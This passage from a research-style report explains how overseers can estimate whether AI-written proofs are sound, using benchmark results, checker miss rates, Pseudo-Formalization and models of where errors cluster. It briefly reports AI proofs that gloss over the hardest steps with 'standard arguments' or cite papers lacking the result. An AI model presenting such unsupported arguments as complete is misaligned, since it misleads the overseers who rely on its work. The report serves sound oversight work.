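The first two counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University (a harness is software that calls AI models many times to draft and check an answer). ProofCouncil got six or seven of the ten right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The uncertainty seems to concern one problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) analyzes nine of the ten problems and counts six passes for the harness and four for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. A later press release from First Proof (2026) implies seven passes for the harness and five for the single query.

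The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, that 0.5 or more counted as correct, and that a system scored zero on any problem it declined. The table combines those results with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

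| System | Models it uses | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, with one prompt per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined five) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Three of these systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they got nine, seven and four right, so an overseer needs to know more than the model's name to set p. The harness matters, and settings such as web search, which all three had, may matter too. Extra computation also raised the cost, from $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone to $1,888 for the ProofCouncil run.

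With only ten problems, the true rates could differ a lot from the scores. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 60 to 98 percent, and seven out of ten with about 40 to 89 percent. The models, the maximum length of the proofs and the scoring all changed between the two batches, so pooling them for a larger sample could be misleading.

A score of zero or ten would set p to 0 or 1, and no evidence could then change the overseer's mind. The formula for a clean check returns 0 when p = 0 and 1 when p = 1, whatever d is. A simple remedy, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives Humanize 1/12, or about 0.08, and ProofCouncil 10/12, or about 0.83.

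First Proof's pass rate is also higher than the share of sound arguments, because solutions with a few easily corrected errors passed in the second batch. An overseer who can get small errors fixed can use the rates as starting probabilities, but they are too high for one who will use the argument exactly as written.

Scores that a system's developers report may not come from reviewing its proofs. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a test of its harness, Ansatz, on the third batch after the solutions were public. A second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and the paper says that these grades are not proof reviews. Developers can also misjudge their own proofs. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that in the informal first batch, in February, the company at first believed its answer to the second problem was likely correct, then concluded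 from expert commentary that it was not.

### Solving a problem and being right about it

First Proof's problems all had a known, fairly short solution. Open problems may not, and success rates on them are much lower. Many come from the hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which are often very hard to answer. Early in 2026, Feng and colleagues graded 200 candidate solutions to open Erdős problems, all produced by a system based on Google's Gemini, and found that 13 (6.5 percent) were meaningfully correct. Some successes on such problems are also less new than they look. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Feng and colleagues distinguish contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress.

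That figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a good warning against collecting candidate proofs of very hard problems and accepting them without checking.

More recent studies of open problems have required proofs in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for such proofs, resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent.

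These are solve rates, the share of problems for which the system found a proof. An overseer needs the share of *offered* arguments that are sound, which can be very different. When Lean rejects every failed attempt, a system with a solve rate of 3 percent can still be right nearly every time it presents a result, provided the formal statement accurately expresses the problem. The two rates are the same when a system answers every problem in words and nobody filters the answers.

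### The October release as a lower bound

By 9 October, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 and revised 14 of the 722 October manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the manuscripts had had few readers, if any, by then, so this figure doesn't show that the other 97.6 percent were sound.

The 17 cases don't all count in the same way. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the 14 revisions involved repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an outdated citation. Some of these changes fixed errors, and others improved the writing. The three withdrawals all came from one sign error, so they are closer to one failure than to three.

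Suppose an overseer treats all 17 as unsound anyway. If 10 percent of the 722 manuscripts were unsound, readers found about a quarter of the bad ones in three days, compared with one in 13 if 30 percent were unsound. Both detection rates are believable for hundreds of technical papers that appeared at once, so the overseer can't tell from these counts whether p is 0.9 or 0.7, only that the error rate isn't zero.

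Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs also need separate estimates. OpenAI's warning about possible errors concerned the results without a Lean proof, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. If the errors are mostly in that group, the average error rate over all 722 manuscripts will be too low for the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which most need an estimate.

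### Adjusting for the case at hand

No comparison group matches a new claim exactly, so the overseer has to ask how the claim differs from the group and whether that difference raises or lowers p.

An overseer who sees only the arguments a developer releases should ask how many problems the model tried, because the share of released arguments that are sound depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems and produces sound arguments for 10 percent of them, leaving 400 sound arguments and 3,600 failures. If 1 percent of the failures get past the developer's own checks, the developer releases 436 arguments, of which 92 percent are sound. If 5 percent get past, it releases 580, of which 69 percent are sound. If the model had instead solved 45 percent of the problems, the rate that Leech and colleagues attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement, and 5 percent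 of the failures got past, 94 percent of the released arguments would be sound. This is the formula for a clean check, with the solve rate as p and the developer's screening as the check.

If a system can decline problems, the starting probability depends on whether it has already submitted a solution. In the third batch of ten problems, Siege submitted five solutions and got three right, so the chance of a correct solution is 3 in 5 once Siege has submitted one and 3 in 10 for a new problem that it might decline. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten and got seven right, so there is no sign that being selective made Siege's submissions more reliable, though five is a very small sample and the underlying models differ.

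The larger the penalty for error, the more selective a system should be. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank scores zero, then submitting an answer raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, that threshold is 0.5, so a system tuned to such a test would submit answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 9, the threshold is 0.9. An overseer who knows how the developers rewarded and penalized answers has some idea of how doubtful the weakest submissions are.

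An argument much longer than 12 pages has more places to go wrong, so p should be lower than First Proof's rate, but not as low as it would be if every page carried the same independent risk. Under that assumption, if 80 percent of 12-page proofs are sound, a 62-page proof has a 32 percent chance of being sound and a 199-page proof about 2 percent. The October release contains a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues report that its result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has replicated. One success doesn't refute the 2 percent figure, but the assumption of equal, independent risk is doubtful anyway, because errors concentrate in difficult steps and a developer may spend more effort checking a long, important paper.

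The field matters partly because it determines how much similar work exists. Three systems solved the second batch's discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reported that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder, but seemed further from the existing literature in direction and method. One problem per field is far too few for a table of error rates by field. It is more practical to ask a specialist whether a known proof could be adapted to the claim.

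Careful writing is little reason to raise p. Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the result.

Earlier checks raise p but leave fewer errors for later checks to find. ProofCouncil's record already includes the benefit of its internal reviews, so having the same models read the proof again would add little. The overseer should identify which checks the claims in the comparison group had already gone through and count only other checks toward d.

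### An estimate from two groups that disagree

Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes a ten-page argument for an open problem in combinatorics, and nobody has formalized it in Lean. Assume the model always offers an answer, so its solve rate equals the share of its arguments that are sound. The same model has been tested on two comparison groups. It got seven out of ten right in First Proof's third batch, but solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Adding one success and one failure to each record gives rates of 0.67 and 0.04.

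First Proof's rate is too high for an open problem, since every problem in it had a proof of at most 12 pages. The Erdős rate is too low for an ordinary one, because Bloom selected the problems partly for difficulty and the model had to write its proof in Lean on a limited budget. Pooling the records would give 9 successes in 78, or 0.12, but that rate would mostly reflect the benchmark with more problems.

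It is better to ask which group the new problem belongs to. Let m be the chance that it resembles First Proof's problems, with a short proof within reach. Then

p = 0.67 × m + 0.04 × (1 − m)

If specialists have worked on the problem for decades, m might be 0.1. If someone posed it last year in a little-read paper, 0.7 would be reasonable. The table shows the starting probability for three values of m and how a clean check would change each.

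| m | Starting probability | After a clean check with d = 0.5 | After a clean check with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Even after a check that would catch nine flaws in ten, the estimate ranges from 0.54 to 0.90, depending on how difficult the overseer judges the problem to be. An hour spent finding out who has tried the problem, and how, could therefore change the estimate as much as another reading of the proof. If the overseer still can't narrow m, they should use both ends of the range in later calculations.

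## Measuring how often a check misses an error

Once an overseer has a starting probability, the effect of a clean check depends on the detection probability, d. The overseer has to measure the checking itself, because a checker's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to d. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded olympiad proofs with only 50 percent accuracy.

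### Testing a checker on known errors

The direct method is to give the checker arguments that people have already judged sound or flawed and count its mistakes. Suppose a test set contains 50 arguments with one known error each and 200 sound arguments. A checker that finds 40 of the errors has a miss rate of 20 percent. If it also flags 10 of the sound arguments, its false alarm rate is 5 percent.

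An argument with several errors is easier to reject, because the checker only has to catch one of them. If a checker catches each error with probability 0.66, d is 0.66 for an argument with one error and 0.88 for an argument with two, provided the misses are independent. Overseers don't know how many errors an argument contains, so the cautious choice is to assume one and set d to 1 minus the miss rate.

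Many published tests report precision, the share of a checker's objections that are right, instead of a false alarm rate. Precision depends on how common errors are. When 70 percent of arguments are sound, a checker with d = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 20 percent is right in 66 percent of its rejections. When 95 percent are sound, the same checker is right in only 19 percent of its rejections, because out of 1,000 arguments it rejects 45 unsound ones and 190 sound ones. An overseer who moves a checker from one kind of argument to another should therefore carry over the false alarm rate and recalculate the precision.

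### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah and colleagues designed a method for checking proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. It keeps ordinary mathematical language but divides the proof into self-contained parts, as a formal proof does. An AI model does all the work, in five stages:

1. The model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the proof that leads from one to the other. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, but never in a circle.
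2. The model compares the rewritten version with the original and corrects any module that does not match.
3. In a separate call for each module, the model decides whether the conclusion follows from the premises, assuming that the other modules it uses are correct.
4. A further call, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which ones count. The user sets how strict it should be, and an overseer should choose the same standard that p refers to.
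5. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One olympiad solution shows how dividing a proof into modules can help a model catch errors. Early on, the solution proves that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The lemma's module puts the exact wording of the earlier result next to the step that uses it, and the model caught the mistake.

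Shorter inputs should also help, because language models tend to do worse as their input grows. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the modules are short and the nesting is shallow, the text needed for each check does not grow with the length of the proof.

The translation is the weak point because if the model corrects an error while rewriting the proof, as ChatGPT-6 did when it replaced a wrong factorization in the Lean version, the later stages check a proof that no longer contains the error. The model is told not to make corrections, and the second stage checks for them. Removing the second stage made the results only slightly worse.

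Removing the calibrator's judgment hurt performance much more. When Barkallah and colleagues treated every objection to a module as a real error, the method did worse than a single request to read the whole proof. They also tried checking each original step in its own call, without the rewriting but with the full solution in view. That version took six runs to find as many errors as one ordinary reading, so splitting up the work does not by itself explain the benefit.

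### Results on three sets of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on competition solutions, research papers and AI-written research proofs.

| Test set | Contents | Checking model | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written solutions to 80 competition problems, with every step labeled right or wrong | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs pooled | About 90% |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later disclosed | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs pooled | Roughly 60% |
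| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, with 24 errors that referees identified | GPT-5.5, one run | 66% |

The third test used a stronger model and the other two pooled eight runs, so the last two rows do not show that AI-written proofs are easier to check than papers.

On the competition solutions, an ordinary reading by the same model also found about 90 percent of the errors, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps per solution.

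For the research papers, Barkallah and colleagues looked for updates in which authors admitted to a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. These errors are realistic, but somebody had already found all of them. Undiscovered errors are probably harder to see, so a miss rate of 40 percent is likely too low for them. The scoring was also generous, since a checker got credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection was wrong. The checker also raised several other objections per paper that matched no disclosed error. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the test can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

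The First Proof test is the most relevant for an overseer, because a checker had to identify what was wrong as well as where. The model could search the web for definitions, and it was instructed to check how the proof used each cited result and to look for counterexamples. Its precision was 77 percent, or about five false objections across the 16 proofs. An ordinary reading with the same extra instructions had almost the same precision, 76 percent, but found only 54 percent of the errors.

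With 24 errors, a score of 66 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 47 to 82 percent. For an argument with a starting probability of 0.7, a clean result raises the probability to 0.87 if d is 0.66, and to between 0.81 and 0.93 across that range. The test provides very little evidence about false alarms on whole proofs, because only three of the 16 proofs were correct. A checker that wrongly objected to half of all sound proofs would still have a one in eight chance of passing all three.

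The 16 proofs are also unusually clear-cut. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 solutions and discarded those from one system because each contained so many errors. They then kept only the solutions that the referees unanimously rated essentially flawless or unanimously sent back for major revisions. Errors that experts disagree about are probably harder for a model to catch too.

### Why repeated checks add little

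If each run misses an error independently with probability 0.34, the chance that k runs all miss it is 0.34ᵏ. Two runs would then find 88 percent of errors, and four would find 99 percent. In the First Proof test, repeating the check raised the share of errors found from 66 to only 71 percent, or about one more error out of 24. That gain is too small to estimate precisely, but two independent runs should have found about four more errors than the repeated runs did.

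One reason is that, to save money, the repeated runs all used the same translation, so none of them could catch an error that the translation had dropped. This can't be the main reason, because repeating the ordinary reading, which involved no translation, hardly helped either. GPT-5.5 seems to have missed mostly the same errors each time.

These numbers fit a simple model in which 29 percent of errors are blind spots that the checker never catches, and each run catches any other error 93 percent of the time. One run then finds 66 percent of all errors, two find almost 71 percent, and a hundred still find 71 percent. If an overseer starts with 0.7 confidence that an argument is correct, one run that finds no error raises it to 0.87, and further clean runs can raise it to at most 0.89. An overseer who treated four clean runs as independent would reach 0.99.

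Repeating the check helped more on the competition solutions and the research papers, where the model was smaller. An overseer therefore has to measure how much repeating a check helps for the kind of argument being checked.

Difficulty probably accounts for some of the overlap. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and experts confirmed 26 errors. Four propositions had errors in two of the three runs, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have produced about 0.5 such cases. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the errors are incidental rather than systematic, because no proposition had errors in all three runs. The propositions with errors were harder. Their standard human proofs average 755 words, compared with 153 for propositions where the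 AI cited exactly the same earlier results as the human proof. The study covered writing proofs rather than checking them, but a step that is hard to get right is often hard to check as well.

The overlap gets worse when the checker helped produce the proof. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues on systems in which one AI model writes proofs and another grades them until one passes. The grader sometimes misses a basic mistake shared by a whole family of attempts, a failure that Dang and colleagues call a "Cognitive Well". Because the writer stops only when the grader passes a proof, any errors that remain are ones the grader missed, and another check by the same grader is of little use. Dang and colleagues addressed this by giving the grader individual lemmas from the proof in a fresh context.

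The overseer can also make checks more independent by using a model from another developer, having someone recompute a constant instead of reading its derivation, or searching for counterexamples to the conclusion. Two checkers that use different methods may still miss the same errors. To measure how often they do, the overseer can run both checkers on the same known errors and count those that neither catches.

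Suppose one checker misses 34 errors out of 100 and another misses 40. If the misses were independent, about 14 errors would get past both, and the pair would have a d of 0.86. If both miss the same 28, the pair has a d of 0.72, and the second checker adds only six percentage points to the 66% the first finds alone.

### False alarms

Rejecting a proof whenever any run objects also increases false alarms. If each run wrongly rejected 10 percent of sound proofs, independently of the others, eight runs would reject 57 percent of them. Someone therefore has to examine each objection before it counts against a proof.

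A false alarm can be convincing, as one was for an August result from OpenAI about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an early review objected that a condition in a lemma looked reversed. The condition involved the probability that an event fails, which the manuscript marked with a bar over the event's symbol. Software had dropped the bar while extracting text from the PDF, so the formula gave the probability of success instead. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which could even have a counterexample, but it was withdrawn after a comparison with the typeset manuscript.

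Reviewers working from the same extracted text could all have raised the same objection, so their agreement would have been weak evidence of an error. If an objection depends on a sign, an index or a single assumption, the overseer should first check the original document.

In the study of Euclid's propositions, an AI judge examined the 1,395 proofs from the three Claude Opus 4.6 runs and flagged 29. Two mathematically trained experts, who both co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, confirmed 26 of these as errors. The other three flags had the same cause. Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, as stated, required only an argument about square numbers, but the human proof used for comparison also dealt with cubes, so the judge concluded that the AI had left out a case.

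The judge's precision was therefore 90 percent, and its false alarm rate was about 0.2 percent, or three in nearly 1,370 sound proofs. Its instructions help explain the low rate. It was supposed to record an error only if the defect belonged to a short list of types, and to give borderline proofs the benefit of the doubt. Rules like these reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

Nobody properly measured how many errors the judge missed. The experts read 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from the human one and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 15 percent in that group. They did not sample the 934 proofs that followed the same path as the human proof but cited results in more or less detail. If 2 percent of the proofs that the judge passed contained an error, it missed about 27, more than it found. The judge's objections deserve to be taken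 seriously, but we don't know how much confidence a pass justifies. The same judge flagged none of the 930 proofs by the newer models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which is encouraging, but without a measured d this can't show that those proofs are free of errors.

### How far experts agree

All these tests rely on people to say which arguments contain errors, and people miss errors too. The experts who reviewed the Lean statements for the *Annals* papers overlooked mistakes in 11 of 50 files. The First Proof test can't show how often mathematicians disagree about a proof, because Barkallah and colleagues removed the cases without a unanimous verdict. The two reviews of the Ehrhart proof illustrate one kind of disagreement, over whether an argument gives enough detail to be verified. Mathematicians can often settle such disputes by filling the gap or finding a step that fails, as happened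 when the missing bar was found.

Research on AI safety often has no comparable way to settle a dispute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

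Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement by chance would be about 50 percent.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
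| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only among researchers who were strongly confident afterward. The 68 percent figure is based on 65 comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, also reports low agreement among its human annotators. Their Krippendorff's alpha for choosing the better of two proposals was 0.238, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

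For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures apply to easy cases, but an overseer who asks one researcher about an ordinary pair learns very little about what a second researcher would say.

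The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's choices 60 percent of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal and the models used little text and no web search. This is a fair reason not to treat the scores as upper limits.

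If an overseer has no prior view about which of two similar proposals experts would prefer, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time raises the probability that they would prefer the one it picks from 0.5 to 0.6. The benchmark measures only expert preference. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better, so the benchmark can't provide a d for claims about safety.

An overseer can still measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. If one proposal in each pair really is better, a judge that reverses its choice after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. In one test in *What Proves You Wrong*, an AI judge made the same choice in both orders for 65 of 90 pairs and reversed its choice for the other 25. It was therefore wrong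 in at least 25 of its 180 judgments, or 14 percent, not counting any pairs it got wrong in both orders.

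## Updating when some steps of an argument pass

When someone checks half the steps of a proof and finds no error, the formula for a clean check still applies, but the overseer has to work out d, which depends on where the errors are likely to be. The steps that passed may or may not be informative about the rest. For a proof of 40 steps in which 20 have passed, three assumptions about its errors lead to quite different answers.

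### Equal, known risk at every step

Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The proof is sound only if all 40 steps are right, so the starting probability is 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.669. If 20 steps pass a perfect check, only the other 20 can still be wrong, and the probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. In the formula, d is 0.55, slightly more than half because some unsound proofs have errors in both halves.

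Real checkers miss errors. Suppose the checker passes over 34 percent of them, as GPT-5.5 did on AI-written research proofs. A step that passes is then right with probability

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.34) = 0.9966

and the whole proof is sound with probability 0.9966²⁰ × 0.99²⁰, or 0.764. Even if the same checker read all 40 steps and found nothing, the figure would reach only 0.872.

Under this assumption, the check gives no evidence about the steps that nobody read. The chance that all 20 of them are right is 0.818 both before and after the check. Confidence in the whole argument rises only because the steps that passed are no longer in doubt. Twenty good steps can't change the estimate for the unread ones, because the overseer treats the 1 percent error rate as certain.

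### An unknown error rate

An overseer is rarely that certain. Suppose the system that wrote the proof gets either 0.1 percent or 3 percent of its steps wrong on problems like this one, and the overseer considers the two rates equally likely. Any 20 steps are all correct with probability 0.999²⁰ = 0.980 at the low rate and 0.97²⁰ = 0.544 at the high rate. The overseer's probability that they are all correct is the average, 0.762.

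Twenty clean steps are more likely at the low rate, so a perfect check that finds nothing raises the probability of the low rate from 0.5 to

0.980 / (0.980 + 0.544) = 0.643

The chance that the other 20 steps are all correct is now 0.643 × 0.980 + 0.357 × 0.544, or 0.824, up from 0.762, although nobody has checked them. The chance that the whole proof is sound rises from 0.628 to 0.824. With a checker that misses 34 percent of errors, the chance rises to 0.804 for the unchecked steps and to 0.758 for the whole proof.

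The size of this increase depends on how unsure the overseer was about the error rate. If the two possible rates were 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the probability that the unread half is correct would rise only from 0.822 to 0.830.

Here the overseer is learning about the author, so checking steps from another proof would work just as well if the same system wrote that proof with the same error rate. If 100 steps from that proof were checked and all were correct, the probability that 20 unread steps are all correct would be 0.958.

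Finding an error in the checked steps also lowers confidence in the unchecked ones. Suppose the perfect check finds exactly one error among the 20 steps, and someone repairs it correctly. The high error rate now has a probability of 0.94, and the unread half is free of errors with probability 0.568. The repaired proof is therefore less likely to be sound than it was before the check, when the probability was 0.628. If the error rate had been known to be 1 percent, the repaired proof would be sound with probability 0.818, the same as if the check had found no error. An overseer who doesn't know the author's error rate should therefore treat even a repaired mistake as a reason to read more of the proof.

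### Errors concentrated in the hard steps

Now suppose that 20 of the steps are routine and 20 are hard. Routine steps are wrong 0.1 percent of the time and hard ones 1.9 percent, so the average is still 1 percent. The starting probability is 0.668, almost the same as with equal risks. But if the 20 steps that pass are the routine ones, the probability rises only to 0.681. About 94 percent of the unsound proofs have errors only among the hard steps, which weren't checked, so d is 0.06.

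The table compares the three assumptions.

| Assumption about errors | Before the check | After 20 clean steps, perfect check | After 20 clean steps, 34% of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same known risk at every step | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.764 |
| Same risk at every step, rate unknown | 0.628 | 0.824 | 0.758 |
| Errors mostly in the 20 unchecked steps | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.677 |

A report that "half the steps have been verified" fits every row of the table. Knowing which half was checked matters much more than improving the checker, because when the errors are mostly in the unchecked steps, even a perfect check raises confidence by about one percentage point.

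A good record on routine steps also shouldn't carry over to hard ones. When the error rate is unknown, finding no errors in the routine steps raises confidence in unread hard steps only if reliability on one kind tends to go with reliability on the other. A system that never makes algebra mistakes may still be unreliable when a step needs a new idea.

### Finding out which assumption fits

The overseer can test these assumptions on past arguments from the same source, if people have checked every step. One test is to split each argument in two and see whether the second half is clean more often when the first half is clean. If every step has the same known risk of error, the result of the first half doesn't change the odds for the second. With the two unknown rates above, the second half is clean 82 percent of the time when the first half is clean, and 56 percent of the time when it isn't.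 A hundred arguments would show a gap of that size more often than not.

A simpler statistic is the share of flawed arguments that contain more than one error. For 40-step proofs, the expected share is 18 percent if every step has a 1 percent risk of error, and 46 percent if the risk per step is 0.1 percent in some proofs and 3 percent in others. The share is also 18 percent if errors are concentrated in the hard steps, so it can't be used to detect that pattern. To detect it, someone has to label the steps as routine or hard before knowing which are wrong. Labels added afterward are nearly worthless, since any step looks harder once it has failed.

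The First Proof reviews and the study of Euclid's *Elements* suggest that serious gaps in AI proofs concentrate in the hard steps. Small slips, such as the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers, are probably spread more evenly. An overseer who worries about a fatal gap should therefore assume that errors concentrate in the hard steps. For typos and edge cases, assuming equal risk at every step may be a fair approximation, although some small slips, such as a sign error, can also be fatal.

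Without any such record, the overseer can average over the three assumptions. If each gets a weight of one third, the probability rises from 0.655 to 0.768 after a perfect check of 20 steps finds no errors, provided that those 20 are the routine steps in any proof whose errors concentrate in the hard ones. The weights change too. The assumption that errors concentrate in the hard steps goes from 0.33 to 0.38, because it made a clean result almost certain. The more predictable it was that the checked steps would pass, the more the overseer should suspect that any error is in the unchecked steps.

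### Hume's argument about long chains

If each step in a chain of reasoning can go wrong, the risk of error grows with the length of the chain. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this worry to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. When each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. On this reasoning, people should trust an elaborate theorem less than many ordinary beliefs.

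Hume's argument also applies to groups. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, point out that if every mathematician is an imperfect reasoner, the whole community is one large imperfect reasoner, and everything it has ever concluded must have some probability of being mistaken. They suggest that the same would hold for any future community of AI mathematicians, since they too would be physical systems. Finding a better reasoner would only reduce the error rate, not eliminate it.

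But a nonzero risk may be tiny, and fallibility alone doesn't show that long proofs are probably wrong. That conclusion also assumes that errors are independent and that a proof is a single chain, which fails if any step is wrong. Viteri and DeDeo dispute the second assumption. A written proof runs from start to finish, but it keeps returning to the same earlier claims, so its claims form a network. If two separate routes lead to a conclusion, an error in one leaves the other intact.

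Suppose the steps of the 40-step proof form two arguments of 20 steps each, either of which would be enough to prove the claim. With a 1 percent risk of error per step, each argument is sound with probability 0.818. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is (1 − 0.818)², or 3.3 percent, compared with 33 percent if the 40 steps form a single chain. Viteri and DeDeo compare this redundancy to John von Neumann's result that engineers can build a reliable computer from faulty components by giving signals several paths.

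### Viteri and DeDeo's network model

Viteri and DeDeo model a proof as a network of claims, each of which the reader believes to be true or false at any moment. Two claims are linked when one invokes the other. The reader becomes more inclined to believe a claim if its premises seem true, which is deduction, or if its consequences seem true, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 does little to reassure anyone about arithmetic, but it does support the axioms it starts from.

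The strength of a link, β, corresponds to an error rate

ε = 1 / (1 + e²ᵝ)

so a stronger link means that the reader makes fewer mistakes in passing from one claim to the next. In the main simulations, the reader begins by mildly favoring the proof, with each claim believed at 0.75. The program then repeatedly revisits claims and may switch the belief in each, depending on the current beliefs about its neighbors. The degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of the time that the reader holds it to be true.

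In a network of this kind, small changes in the error rate can have very large effects. Influence fades exponentially along any one path, as Hume's argument implies, but the number of paths between two claims can grow exponentially with distance. Once the error rate is low enough, the growth in paths makes up for the fading, and belief spreads through the whole network. In several of the examples, this happens at an error rate of roughly 10 percent. Viteri and DeDeo call this jump, which can't happen in a single chain, an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes such as freezing.

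To see whether real proofs have enough paths, they extracted the networks of 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs range from the induction principle, with 40 nodes, to a version of Euclid's geometry, with 174,597 nodes. They added networks for four human-written texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem.

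At an error rate of 1 percent per step, the degree of belief in the theorem ended above 0.99 for most of the Coq proofs, higher than the reader's confidence in any single step. For the four color theorem, it reached 0.989. That proof's network has 12,407 nodes. If they formed a single chain with the same error rate, the chance of an error-free proof would be practically zero.

Real proofs also fall into modules, groups of claims with many more links to each other than to the rest. A reader can become confident about one module while still doubting another. Doubt can spread between linked claims as easily as confidence, so this separation limits how much an error in one module lowers confidence in the others.

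### The danger of leaning on the conclusion

In the simulations, raising deductive or abductive confidence too far relative to the other weakened belief in a proof instead of strengthening it. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox. When abduction dominates, influence runs only from conclusions down to premises, and most of the paths that made the network strong disappear. Belief in the proof then depends on belief in its conclusion, and even excellent axioms can't overcome a doubt about the theorem.

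They give an example from programming. Someone who is fairly sure of a fact writes a program to check it, and the output contradicts the fact. The natural reaction is to look for a bug. If the output had agreed, the same person might never have looked. A reader who already accepts a theorem can miss a gap in its proof in the same way, so an overseer has good reason to ask reviewers what they believed about the claim before they read the argument.

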